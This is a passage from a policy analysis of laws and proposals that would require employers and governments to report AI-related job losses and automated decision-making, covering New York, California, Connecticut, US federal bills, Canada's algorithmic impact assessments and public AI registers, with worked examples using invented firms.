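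Or perhaps employers did not understand the question. National Law Review points out that they may wonder whether they have to answer, since the statute has not changed. They also have no definition of "technological innovation or automation" and may not know whether it has to be the only cause of a layoff or just one of several. An insurer that buys software to save money and then dismisses its examiners might sincerely call that an economic layoff.

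The 162 employers seem more likely to have all left the box empty because that was easiest than because of confusion alone. Nobody had told them when they must tick it, and ticking it could only cause trouble. If each had interpreted a vague question for itself, a few cautious ones would probably have ticked the box, since most large firms have automated something. The result of zero does not show how many of the layoffs involved AI, and even a statistical upper limit would depend on employers having answered honestly.

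Researchers could learn more by finding companies that publicly blamed AI for a round of layoffs and reading their New York notices for the same round. If such a company left the AI box blank, researchers could rule out that it did so because AI played no part, unless its public statement was wrong or it cut the New York jobs for a different reason.

### California's new contents

SB 951 puts its questions into the statute, so a California employer cannot treat them as optional. Alder, the fictional insurer that replaces 60 typists with a system for reading handwriting, shows what the answers might look like. If it laid them off in California, its notice would have to begin with the words "This notice is for a technology displacement". The AI-related contents, according to the text in GovBuddy, would then be:

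- the number, occupation and work location of the layoffs substantially due to the technology (60 data-entry clerks at Alder's claims office);
- the job functions that the technology will automate (reading handwritten claim forms and typing them into a database);
- the specific category or type of system (handwriting recognition).

Alder must also supply what California requires in every notice, including the federal items and, since January 2026, details of local job-search help, a description of the state's food assistance programme and working contact details for the employer.

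The entry on job functions is the only place where a decision role might appear. An insurer that laid off 60 examiners ought to write that they assessed claims and decided whether to pay them. It might write "claims processing" instead, and the statute does not specify how much detail is enough. Even a full answer would describe only the examiners' former work, so the state would not learn whether the new system refuses claims on its own or passes them to the remaining examiners.

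Employers decide how much of a layoff AI caused. The notice must include the information about AI only if the technology caused the layoff "in whole or in substantial part", and the statute does not define "substantial". Suppose a company loses a large client and cuts 200 jobs, 40 of which would have survived if it had not also bought AI software. AI then accounts for a fifth of the layoff, and companies with these same figures might differ on whether to report the 40 jobs.

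The statute also covers "other automated technology" without defining it, so a warehouse that installs robots to lift boxes would file the same kind of notice as a bank that installs software to refuse loans. The quarterly summaries won't help much with tracking decisions unless the state's Employment Development Department separates such cases. It could try to do this using the entries on job functions and type of system.

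The law should apply from 1 January 2027, not from July 2027 as Giella reports. Its text sets no start date, and California statutes without one normally take effect on 1 January of the following year. The previous amendment to the same section did so in 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *California Expands WARN Requirements*. Giella's date probably comes from SB 947, which the governor signed on the same day and which does start in July 2027. An employer that gives notice on 1 January could begin its layoffs on 2 March.

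California should produce plenty of notices to examine. The state processed 622 notices covering 32,963 workers between 1 July and 30 November 2026, according to Money Tracker Daily's *California Layoffs November 2026* (2026). That is more workers in five months than New York's notices covered in nearly a year. If California employers declare no AI layoffs in the first year, it would be harder to attribute that to a vague checkbox, though employers could still disagree about what counts as substantial.

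### How SB 951 narrowed

The bill began as the California Worker Technological Displacement Act, a separate law with its own trigger. The table shows how its main terms changed, based on the drafts and a summary of the April version by the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

| Version | Layoffs covered | Notice period | Required role of AI or automation | Permanent stops in hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
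| April 2026 | 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever is less | 90 days | The whole or primary cause | Notice to the state and the local workforce board |
| 22 June 2026 | 50 workers within 30 days | 60 days | The whole cause | Notice to the state |
| Signed 30 September 2026 | Any layoff, closure or relocation that already needs a notice | 60 days | The whole cause or a substantial part | A state study, due by 1 January 2028 |

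California's union federation sponsored the bill, and a broad group of business associations, including the state's Chamber of Commerce, opposed it. In July the Assembly committee proposed making the bill's layoff notice part of the existing WARN law. According to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, the result leaves the old thresholds, notice period and penalties unchanged.

The final law is broader than the June draft in one respect. The draft covered only layoffs "caused in whole" by AI, so almost any employer could have avoided it by pointing to one other cause, such as weak sales.

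Most other changes removed information or protection. The April draft covered independent contractors who had worked for at least six months. It also required employers to name the system's supplier, justify using the system and state whether they offered retraining. At companies with more than 100 workers, it would have given people losing their jobs the first chance to bid for other openings. The signed law includes none of these provisions.

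Losing the duty to report hiring stops mattered most for anyone tracking decision roles, because those reports would have described the job functions involved. The duty remained after the move into the WARN law, with a penalty of up to $500 a day, but later amendments removed it, according to the versions published by CalMatters.

The study that replaced it may be thin. The statute lists four possible subjects, including how businesses use AI and whether employers should have to give public notice of hiring stops, but the report need cover only "one or more" of them. Another of the four is a summary of existing research, so the department could meet its obligation with a literature review. The legislature would then have no new data from employers on which to base a wider trigger.

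A separate review might reopen the question. *Is California reimagining WARN for the AI era?* (Burns, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to California's WARN law within 180 days, with particular attention to making it a better early-warning tool. The recommendations were due in mid-November. The order placed no new duties on private employers.

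### Connecticut's act and New York's bill

Connecticut requires both kinds of disclosure in a single statute. Under Public Act 26-15, which Governor Ned Lamont signed in June 2026, companies must tell job applicants when they use AI in hiring or other employment decisions, according to Giella. The act also uses WARN notices to establish whether job cuts are connected to AI or other technological change. It took effect in October, so employers have had barely two months to file under it. The notice to applicants comes closer than the WARN notice to recording who makes a decision, but an applicant who learns that an employer used AI still may not know whether a person could have changed the result.

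In New York, Senator Cooney introduced bill S8928 in January 2026 to write the state's question about AI into law. Its findings state that WARN notices do not currently identify whether job losses are linked to AI. The statute does not require them to, but the findings do not mention the state's existing checkbox, which employers had left empty for ten months.

The New York State Senate bill *Artificial intelligence workforce impact transparency act* (2026) would remove several of the doubts about that checkbox. Every notice would have to state whether AI or automation had caused the job losses "in whole or in part", so an employer could no longer leave the question blank and would know that a partial cause counts. The employer would also give the percentage of positions affected and a brief description of the technology, as far as it knew them. The Department of Labor would keep a database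 of the answers and publish quarterly summaries by sector and location.

S8928 uses a looser test of cause than California's law. In the example of 200 job cuts, 40 of them due to software, a New York employer would clearly have to declare AI as a partial cause and could put the share at 20%. The test also covers technology that has "replaced or materially altered the duties" of the people affected, so it might cover a system that took over an examiner's decisions some time before the examiner lost the job. However, the bill does not require employers to list those duties, so California's notices would contain more about the work.

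S8928 would also create a two-year pilot programme to check whether employers comply and whether their data are accurate, which neither the existing checkbox nor SB 951 does. But the section that creates the pilot would expire two years after the act took effect, while the final report would be due 90 days after the pilot ended. Even if the pilot started on the day the act took effect, the duty to report would lapse before the report was due.

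### What a layoff trigger misses

All of these rules apply only when an employer ends many jobs at about the same time. Burns notes that automation may instead reduce a workforce through attrition, restructuring or lower recruitment. Birch, the fictional insurer whose system settles nine claims in ten, could rely on attrition. If 15% of its 40 examiners left each year and it replaced none of them, it would have about 18 after five years. No more than six would have left in any one year, so Birch would never have owed a notice.

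A growing company could give decisions to AI without shrinking its staff. If Birch's claims doubled and its system handled all the extra ones, the company would avoid hiring another 40 examiners, but no one would lose a job. The hiring-stop notice in the early drafts of SB 951 might have applied if Birch had permanently stopped recruiting examiners, but not if it had only slowed recruitment.

When a company replaces a contractor with AI, the resulting layoff notice can omit AI as a cause. Suppose Birch had been sending some of its claims to an agency with 80 assessors, and cancelled the contract once its software could do the work. The agency might have to file a WARN notice, but it could truthfully give the lost contract as the reason and may not know why Birch cancelled. Birch would know, but it would owe no notice because it dismissed none of its own employees. Some New York employers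 have given the end of a contract as their reason, so some of the state's 750 notices could stem from a change of this kind, though nobody has shown that any do.

Layoffs of small teams don't trigger a notice because the thresholds are based on the number of workers, regardless of what those workers decide. A group of 12 can settle thousands of cases a year, as Montefiore's nurses may have done. Even the April draft of SB 951 would have covered a group that size only at an employer with 48 workers or fewer. Lowering the threshold further would cover more decision roles, but also many small-firm layoffs that don't involve such roles.

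Another New York proposal, the automation displacement protection act, would use a longer period. According to National Law Review, it would apply when the positions and hours that automation eliminates over any 12 months reach a quarter of total workforce time. This would catch a large cut even if a company split it into small batches over several months. Birch's attrition of 15% a year would still fall below the threshold.

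None of these changes would cover cases where a system takes over a decision from a person who stays employed, as happened when Birch first installed its software.

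## Regular reports on AI, jobs and human oversight

Periodic reporting would cover a company like Birch, the fictional insurer that gave its small claims to an AI system without dismissing anyone, because companies would have to file whether or not they had cut jobs. A company that had changed nothing would report zero, so the labour department would not have to guess whether a missing report meant that nothing had changed. The department could find the companies that had not filed by checking the reports against its list of employers.

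Regular reports also let readers compare one year with the next. A company's estimate of the jobs it has lost to AI may be inaccurate, but if the company calculates it the same way every year, a rise from 10 to 60 still suggests that losses have grown. However, the information arrives late, because each report covers a period that has already ended.

### Four numbers every quarter

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill of this kind in November 2025. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), listed companies and federal agencies would report to the Department of Labor within 30 days of the end of each quarter. They would give four numbers for their workforce in the United States:

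- people laid off because AI replaced or automated the functions they performed;
- people hired because the employer adopted AI;
- posts that someone held during the previous quarter and that the employer has decided not to fill, again because AI took over their functions;
- people the employer is retraining, or helping to retrain, because of AI.

Each number covers only changes "substantially due" to AI, and the bill does not define "substantially". Employers would also report their industry code, and the department could require more information about effects on jobs. Representative Steven Horsford and two colleagues introduced a House version in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026) has the same fields and wording.

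The number of unfilled posts is the most useful addition to the information in layoff notices. If Birch were a listed company and lost six examiners in a year without replacing them, it would have to report those six posts here. But if an examiner left in February and Birch decided in August not to replace her, it would not have to count her post, because nobody held it between April and June, the quarter before the decision. A company could therefore keep posts out of the figures by leaving them "under review" for six months.

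The bill requires an employer to disclose "any" AI-related job impact it experienced, but does not say whether an employer that experienced none has to file. It also contains no penalty.

The department would publish the results within 60 days of the end of each quarter, so a layoff in early January could be public by the end of May. It would have to publish the underlying data as well as a summary. The bill provides for confidentiality procedures only for unlisted companies, which the department could require to report by issuing a regulation. Listed companies' figures might therefore appear under their names.

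None of the four numbers covers decisions, so Birch could truthfully have reported zero for all four in the quarter when it installed its system and kept all its examiners.

### New York's annual report

New York's legislature passed a broader bill, the AI Labor Information Act, in June 2026. The Senate voted 38 to 22 and the Assembly 105 to 35 (Whittaker, 2026, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*). The final text, *An Act to amend the labor law* (New York State Senate, 2026), compares with the federal bill as follows.

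| | Federal bill | New York bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Listed companies and federal agencies; other companies if the department decides | Businesses operating in the state that have more than 50 employees or a stock-market listing |
| When | Within 30 days of each quarter's end | By 1 March, for the previous calendar year |
| Jobs lost | People laid off | Employees displaced or working fewer hours |
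| Jobs gained | People hired | People hired or working more hours |
| Unfilled posts | Posts held in the previous quarter | Any post previously filled |
| Retraining | Number of people | No question |
| Link to AI | "substantially due" | "due in full or in part" |
| How the firm uses AI | No question | Objectives; frequency and length of use; sensitive personal data |
| Human oversight | No question | "any human oversight", and measures for oversight and risk reduction |
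| Publication | Summary and underlying data, 60 days after the quarter | Aggregate figures, within 120 days of 1 March |

The New York bill does not define artificial intelligence or specify whether an employee who moves to other work within the company has been "displaced". It also does not limit the estimates to jobs in New York, so one employer operating in several states might report its national job losses while another reports only those in New York. The CHRO Association's *New York Senate Passes Bill Mandating Annual AI Workforce Impact Report*, a briefing for heads of human resources, warns that the bill would cover most employers that operate in several states, even those with little presence in New York.

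The important difference for tracking decision roles is that New York would require companies to describe human oversight. The entire field reads "Information regarding any human oversight of artificial intelligence". A company would not have to list the decisions its systems make, count them, or say whether a person can change the outcome. Birch could write "Experienced examiners oversee our claims system", and this would be true whether examiners read every refusal in full or two of them each approved 360 files a day.

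The neighbouring fields do not supply the missing information. National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System for Tracking AI-Related* (2026) states that the bill requires employers to describe the tasks that AI systems perform, but the text requires only the "objectives" of using AI. An objective such as "faster service for policyholders" does not identify those tasks. The "length of use" field could mean hours per day or years since purchase.

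The state's Department of Labor could fix much of this, since the bill requires it to design the reporting form and allows it to add requirements on the hiring and business effects of AI. It could expand the oversight line into a table of decisions. However, the bill does not require the department's annual report to include data on oversight, so the public might never see what companies enter in the table.

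### Waiting for the governor

Governor Hochul appears to have neither signed nor vetoed the bill as of 5 December 2026, and she has until the end of the year to decide. On 4 November, 388 of the 759 bills that the legislature had passed in 2026 still awaited her decision, according to NYPIRG's *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026). By 23 November she had acted on another batch of 61, signing 40 and vetoing 21, as Clark reported in *Full list* (2026).

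One of those vetoes blocked a bill that would have made AI platforms warn users that AI output may be inaccurate. Hochul objected to its "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach", according to Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*. Her main legal concern was free speech, because the warnings would have applied to artistic work too. That concern applies much less to a staffing report sent to a government department. Her objection to uniformity could still apply, since a bakery chain with 51 employees would fill in the same form as a global bank.

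She could also sign the bill on condition that the legislature amends it next year, as she did with at least five bills in the November batch. One possible concession is to restore the narrower scope of the New York State Senate's original bill, which covered only businesses resident in the state that had more than 100 employees or were publicly listed.

If she signs the existing text in late December, the first reports will be due on 1 March 2027 and will cover 2026. The department would have about two months to produce a form, and employers would have to determine retrospectively whether AI contributed to each job cut in 2026, which most of them had no reason to record at the time. The public would see the first totals by about 29 June, almost 18 months after the earliest events they cover.

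### One round of job cuts, several counts

Even a careful employer may not know what number to put on either form. Rowan, an invented online retailer with 1,000 employees, cuts 100 posts in a year when its sales fall by 8% and it introduces an AI system that decides refund requests and answers some customer emails. Suppose that an all-knowing observer could sort the 100 posts by cause:

- 30 were refund assessors. The system decides refunds now, and Rowan would have cut these posts even if sales had held up.
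- 45 were warehouse packers, who went because there were fewer parcels. AI had no part in their work.
- 25 were customer-service staff. Fewer customers wrote in and the system answered some of those who did. Rowan would have kept these posts if only one of the two changes had happened.

The number that Rowan reports depends on the wording of the law.

| Wording | Source | Posts Rowan would report |
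|---|---|---|
| "due in full or in part" | New York bill | 55, and possibly all 100 |
| "substantially due" | Federal bill | Between 30 and 55 |
| "caused in whole" | June 2026 draft of California's SB 951 | None, although AI alone explains 30 |

New York's wording covers the 55 assessors and customer-service staff. It might also cover the packers if paying for the AI system had strained Rowan's budget and helped force the cuts, because their job losses would then be partly due to the use of AI. The federal wording excludes the packers because no system took over their functions. It includes the 25 customer-service staff only if a cause that was necessary but not sufficient counts as substantial.

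The figure under the California draft is zero because the draft applied only when AI or other automation was the sole cause of at least 50 layoffs (Thomson Reuters, 2026), and the system alone caused only 30.

Real employers do not have the observer's list. Rowan's payroll shows that 100 posts ended, but the causes depend on what the company would have done without the system. Its finance director might reason that an 8% fall in sales accounts for 8% of 1,000 posts, or 80, and attribute the other 20 to AI. The head of customer service might estimate that the system does the work of 45 full-time people and report 45. Both methods are defensible, but neither gives the right answer under any of the three wordings.

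Adding up thousands of reports would not remove this error if most employers erred in the same direction. New York's empty checkboxes suggest that they might, at least when they report to the state. Comparisons over time would be more reliable, as long as each company kept the same method. A new finance director who changed the method could halve the company's figure even if no one's job had changed.

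Existing figures already differ in this way. SkillSyncer, which tracks layoffs, had recorded 267 rounds of job cuts in 2026 by 1 July, and 56% of them cited AI or automation as a contributing cause, according to National Law Review. In Gallup polling from June, 1% of laid-off workers named AI as the primary reason. Part of the difference comes from who answered and from counting rounds of cuts instead of people, but the figures would differ even if the same people had answered both questions, because a contributing cause need not be the primary one.

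### The case against reporting, and the replies

Employers' groups regard this uncertainty as a reason to reject the New York bill altogether. The Business Council of New York State makes the fullest case in *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)*, a memo on behalf of more than 3,200 members. It argues that the estimates are "statistically speculative" because nobody can separate the effects of AI from those of the wider economy, routine restructuring and ordinary market shifts, and that the state would be threatening employers with fines over data they cannot isolate.

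David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, says in National Law Review's article that most AI tools make workers more productive and do not directly replace them, apart from clear cases such as chatbots replacing support agents. A company whose designers each finish more work may hire fewer designers three years later without any manager having decided to replace one with AI. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law adds that the totals could mislead legislators, who may not know how employers arrived at them, and this could be worse than having no official totals.

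The Business Council also objects to the reporting burden. Businesses would have to document how often and how long they use AI, even though many employees now use it within email, spreadsheets and search. A company with 60 staff may have nobody whose job includes measuring that. The department could also add requirements, a power the Council calls a "blank check", so employers could not count on the form staying the same. The Council predicts that the paperwork would discourage companies from adopting useful tools.

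Its third objection is that the published totals may reveal trade secrets to competitors, such as which processes a company has automated. The department has to break the totals down by sector, location and business size, so if a county has only one large hospital, a total could describe that hospital alone. The bill has no confidentiality clause and sets no minimum number of companies for a published group.

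Finally, the memo argues that Congress is preparing national AI rules that would probably override the state's, leaving employers with the cost of a short-lived system.

The bill's supporters answer that the state has to plan without knowing the scale of the problem. Senator Michelle Hinchey, the sponsor, told the Senate that nobody knows how many people will lose work to AI or what the unemployment system will need, according to Whittaker. The New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) sets out the case that she and Assemblymember Harry Bronson made with the AFL-CIO, the Communications Workers of America and the Teamsters. They want annual figures by industry and region so that the state can direct training and economic development where they are needed. Hinchey fears that companies will eliminate junior and mid-level jobs,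 which would leave people no route into senior work. Senator Mark Warner argued for the federal bill by saying that "good policy starts with good data", according to his office's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025).

The objection about speculative figures is the hardest to answer, because Rowan's case supports it. Still, calling attribution "impossible" goes too far. Employers attribute job cuts to AI when they have a reason to. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that adopting AI had reduced its workforce, which had fallen by about 21,000 in a year, but it did not say how many of those job losses were due to AI. The CHRO Association thinks attribution may be difficult, but it still advises its readers to tag each layoff, hiring freeze and cut in hours by its relationship to AI. Tags made at the time of a decision would be better evidence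 than an estimate made the following February.

Hinchey has also removed one incentive for companies to underreport how many workers AI displaces. Her earlier bill would have taxed companies that replaced workers with AI, so each displaced employee they declared would have cost them money. She dropped the tax because she couldn't say clearly where the revenue would go. Companies may still suspect that a high count would bring the tax back.

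Employers can be fined up to $500 a day for failing to report, but they have 90 days to correct a violation. The text does not penalise an honest estimate that later looks wrong. A familiar way to protect trade secrets is to withhold totals for groups with very few companies. Reporting does burden small firms, and the original threshold of 100 employees would have spared many of them.

The argument that federal law would soon override state laws was weaker than the memo's word "imminent" implied. The main national proposal in June, the Great American AI Act, was a discussion draft that had not been formally introduced. The law firm Fisher Phillips wrote in *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* that the draft was unlikely to advance before the August recess. The federal jobs bill contains no clause overriding state reporting laws, so if both bills became law, a listed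 company could owe four federal reports and one state report each year.

Critics have proposed less burdensome ways to gather information. Senator George Borrello, who voted against the bill, told the Senate that the Department of Labor could run a survey. A well-designed survey of a few thousand employers would burden far fewer of them and could include follow-up interviews. It would still face the attribution problem, and if answering were voluntary, the companies with the most to hide could decline. Frazier suggests that New York work with AI developers to get more timely information about how people use AI. Developers could report a sudden rise in insurers' use of their models, but they would often not know whether an examiner still made the final decision.

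### Asking who decides

Both bills require employers to explain why jobs changed, which is hard to determine. A state could instead publish a list of decision types, such as paying an insurance claim, refusing a loan, rejecting a job applicant or dismissing an employee. Each company would report who made those decisions last year and who makes them now.

If refunds were on the list, Rowan might report that its assessors settled all 300,000 requests last year. This year, the system settled 270,000 of the 276,000 requests, and supervisors settled the other 6,000 after customers complained. People's share fell from 100% to about 2%. The drop in sales appears in the total number of requests, and Rowan does not have to estimate how many jobs that drop explains. Birch could also report that its examiners settled about 200,000 claims in the year before the system arrived and about 20,000 in the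 year after.

A company can give these answers without estimating causal effects, but it must judge whether a person or the system decided each case. If staff merely approve the system's decisions, the company could still report those decisions as human. The form would therefore need to define substitution and require some evidence about the review, such as override rates and review times. A regulator could check that evidence against software logs, but could not use the logs to check why Rowan dismissed a packer.

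The cost would depend mainly on how many types of listed decision a company makes and whether its software already counts them. Suppose describing and counting one type takes 10 hours at $80 an hour. Rowan, with 12 types, would spend $9,600. A firm with 60 employees that only hires, disciplines and dismisses would spend $2,400. The 10-hour figure is a guess, and companies that keep no record of who decided would pay more in the first year. In later years, companies could copy most of the descriptions.

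A company that automated its refunds in 2023 would report that the system decided them both last year and this year, so the first form should also ask when people last made each type of decision. The method would miss any decision left off the state's list. It would also miss AI that only influences a decision, unless the form had a separate category for recommendations. A simple count would give a $40 refund the same weight as an insurer's refusal to fund an operation, so the state would have to publish separate counts for each type of decision.

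This question could not replace the job figures either. Alder, the insurer that dismissed 60 typists, would report no change, because the typists had made none of the listed decisions. Hinchey could not use the answers to forecast demand for unemployment benefits. The answers would also not ease the Business Council's concern about trade secrets, and might increase it, because they would identify the exact processes a company had automated.

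New York might not need another statute to try this disclosure requirement. If Hochul signs the bill, the department could use its power to add requirements, which the Business Council calls a blank check. A company could challenge the addition by arguing that a change in who decides refunds is neither a hiring impact nor a business impact of AI. A pilot limited to insurers and lenders, which already record their decisions case by case, would keep costs down while the department learned whether the answers were useful.

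## Impact assessments and public registers

An organisation can report who used to make a decision only if it kept a record, and the best time to create that record is before introducing the AI system. While people still make the decisions, their employer can count the cases and measure how long each one takes. A year after the change, it may have to rely on the memories of the remaining staff.

An impact assessment could hold this record. It is a structured account of a decision system's purpose, risks and safeguards, which an organisation usually writes before it uses the system. A public register lists the systems in use, with a short description of each. Outsiders need the register because they can't ask for the assessment of a system they have never heard of. They can also compare the register with the assessments to find systems that have none.

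Governments have mostly applied these tools to themselves. Canada has required assessments of federal systems since 2019 and opened a register in November 2025.

### From questionnaire to impact level

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. It binds federal departments and covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, which are official decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that this includes systems that only advise the officer making the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* extended the directive in 2023 to decisions about the government's own staff, such as hiring and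 performance management.

For each system, the department fills in an online questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. It does so at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and it has to publish the second version. The current edition, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The score then determines the department's duties in four steps:

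1. The answers about risk add up to a raw score.
2. If the answers about mitigation earn at least 80% of the available points, which takes 62 of the 77, the department deducts 15% from the raw score.
3. The result becomes a percentage of the 169 available points.
4. The percentage places the system at one of four impact levels, each with its own duties.

The table shows the main duties in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government has since amended.

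| Level | Score | Human involvement | Other duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | None required | A general published explanation of common results |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | None required | Review by at least one expert; public notice; an individual explanation for anyone refused |
| III (high) | 51–75% | People intervene at set points and make the final decision | Staff training courses; approval by the head of the department |
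| IV (very high) | 76–100% | As for Level III | Review by at least two experts; recurring training; approval by the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

A person must make the final decision only for systems at Level III (about 86 points on the current scale) or above. Below that, a department may let the system decide alone. Even at Level IV, the rule on human involvement sets no minimum for how closely the person must study a case, so a nominal review could satisfy it.

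The questions about data carry up to 55 points, more than any other group, while the question about the type of decision carries up to 8. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they do not know an answer. A team that knows less about its system's risks could therefore end up with fewer duties.

### An AI interviewer at Level I

The Treasury Board Secretariat, which runs the directive, has published an assessment of a tool it wanted to try on its own job applicants. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describe a pilot in which about 350 candidates would record spoken answers to set interview questions. Software from the company Knockri would transcribe the answers, look for behaviours on a prepared list, and give each candidate a percentage score. The Secretariat estimated that human interviewers, who had been doing this work, would need more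 than 400 hours to assess 400 candidates.

It used an earlier edition of the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which allowed up to 126 points for risk and 46 for mitigation. Its answers about risk scored 33 points.

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| An outside party collected the training data | 4 |
| An outside party collected the input data | 4 |
| The system connects to other IT systems | 4 |
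| The system's users did not develop it | 4 |
| The algorithm is a trade secret | 3 |
| The system supports an officer and does not decide alone | 2 |
| The system analyses audio and text files | 2 |
| Ten other answers, at 1 point each | 10 |
| **Raw score** | **33** |

A score of 33 out of 126 is 26.2%, which falls in Level II. But the Secretariat earned 37 of the 46 mitigation points, or 80.4%, so it qualified for the 15% deduction. That lowered the score to 28, or 22%, and moved the project to Level I, where the Secretariat no longer had to seek an expert review or post a notice about the system.

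The Secretariat took one mitigation point for having undertaken a privacy impact assessment, but gave April 2024 as the estimated completion date. It released the algorithmic assessment on 28 February, according to the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*. If only a finished privacy assessment had counted, the project would have lost that point, stayed at Level II and needed the expert review.

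Some of the answers that scored zero are also open to dispute. The Secretariat said the system would make no assessments requiring judgment or discretion, although it wanted the software partly because interviewers' judgments could be biased. It also said the system would not use personal information as input, but later in the form it wrote that Knockri would keep candidates' email addresses and audio recordings.

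The Secretariat planned for a human resources adviser to review every candidate during the pilot, although neither Level I nor Level II requires a person to take part.

### Traces of the human decision-maker

The questionnaire contains some evidence of substitution. If Birch, the fictional insurer that automated its small claims, were a Canadian department, it would have to answer the questions in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). For claims under $5,000, it would report that the decisions are fully automated and require judgment, that the system has major impacts on staff roles, and that it applies to 76% to 99% of clients. From these answers, a reader could work out that a system now makes most decisions of a kind that requires judgment, which none of the layoff notices or jobs reports would show.

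The reader would still have to infer who made the decisions before. One question on the form is whether the system will perform an assessment "that is not currently completed by a human". A department that answers yes has to describe the new function. Birch's examiners already assess claims, so Birch would answer no and would not have to describe anything. The form therefore produces more detail about new work than about work that people are losing.

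The questions about oversight have a similar weakness. Departments state whether they log overrides and train staff about automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion too readily, but they do not have to publish how often staff override the system. Birch could have two hurried examiners approve everything and still report partial automation and a working override log.

In partial automation, a system can also take over one stage of a decision entirely. Canada's immigration department uses a model to automatically approve the eligibility of routine visitor visa applications, according to the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*. For these applications, an officer no longer decides eligibility but still checks whether the applicant is admissible and makes the final decision. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (2023) assessed a similar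 tool for work permits at 52 points and Level II, so the directive did not require a person at that stage either.

Readers cannot safely compare scores from different years. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that manages employment insurance work show 30 points and Level I. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a similar project to reduce an insurance backlog show only 27 points but Level II, most likely because the maximum score changed between editions. To track handovers over time, analysts would do better to compare the answers about automation and judgment.

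### Missing assessments

*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from the Starling Centre at Western University that 4% of 303 automated Canadian government tools, or about 12, had a publicly available government assessment. Some of the 303 may not make or support administrative decisions, so the figure is not a compliance rate, but it is small for a duty that began in 2019. The World Privacy Forum found in August 2024 that nearly half of the published assessments concerned immigration.

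The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's own *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* identified problems with the publication of expert reviews and the timing of assessments' release. An assessment released after a system launches comes too late for anyone to object to the plan.

A register can make such gaps visible if each entry links to the assessment. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the law scholar Scassa recommended these links, noting that assessments are meant to be on the government's portal "and some are". She added that if an assessment is not public, the register could at least show whether the department had done one.

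### Registers in four countries

Canada's register opened with more than 400 systems from 42 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). Das and colleagues, who analysed all 409 entries, point out that the government has more than 200 departments and agencies, so about four in five do not appear. The register does not show which of the absent bodies use no AI.

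About 86% of the listed systems are for government employees rather than direct use by the public, but they can still affect people outside government. One is a border agency tool that ranks and flags travellers using 28 banks of personal data. Its entry gives almost no information about how officers review the flags, so a reader cannot tell whether officers treat flags as hints or, in practice, stop whoever is flagged. Das and colleagues found the same omission across the register, and little information about staff training. They also found no entry under the name Chinook, a widely discussed tool for processing visa and permit applications.

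The study covers only what departments wrote, so it cannot show how officers behave. Officers in a department that wrote nothing about reviewing flags may still review every one carefully.

The government may still add better questions. It consulted the public on the next version between January and March 2026 and planned to publish the results in the autumn, according to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*.

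Britain, the Netherlands and the United States have older registers. The counts in the table come from different dates, so they are not a ranking.

| Register | Count | Coverage | Information on human roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's AI Register | 409 systems, November 2025 | 42 of more than 200 federal bodies | No separate field |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | 33 records, January 2025 | Compulsory for central departments since 2024 | Human review, and the process before the tool |
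| Dutch algorithm register | About 5% of the 433 AI systems that auditors identified in 2024 | National and local government | Human intervention |
| US federal inventory of AI uses | More than 1,700 uses, December 2024 | 37 agencies; excludes individual military uses | Extra questions for uses that affect rights or safety |

The British count comes from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, and departments have added records since. Entries under the standard are long, so 33 records may hold more useful information than several hundred rows of an inventory. But the lack of a record for a benefits tool does not mean that the benefits office has none.

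The Dutch figure is the best evidence on how complete a register is because it draws on a separate list of systems. The Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they used or were testing, then checked how many were in the register. Without such a list, a register with hundreds of entries can look nearly complete even if many systems are missing.

American AI inventories have had problems with accuracy as well as coverage. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that 15 of the 20 agencies that had submitted inventories had incomplete or inaccurate entries. A growing total is also hard to interpret, because agencies may be using more AI or getting better at listing what they already had.

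### Europe's postponed duties on firms

The EU's AI Act applies some of these duties to private organisations that use "high-risk" AI systems, including tools for hiring, promotion, dismissal and credit scoring. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment separate from the privacy amendments that the EU is still negotiating, has postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

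Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer will have to inform the affected workers and their representatives that they will be subject to it. This helps warehouse staff when a system will decide their shifts or dismissals. It does less for a recruiter whose screening work the system takes over, because the system assesses the applicants, not the recruiter.

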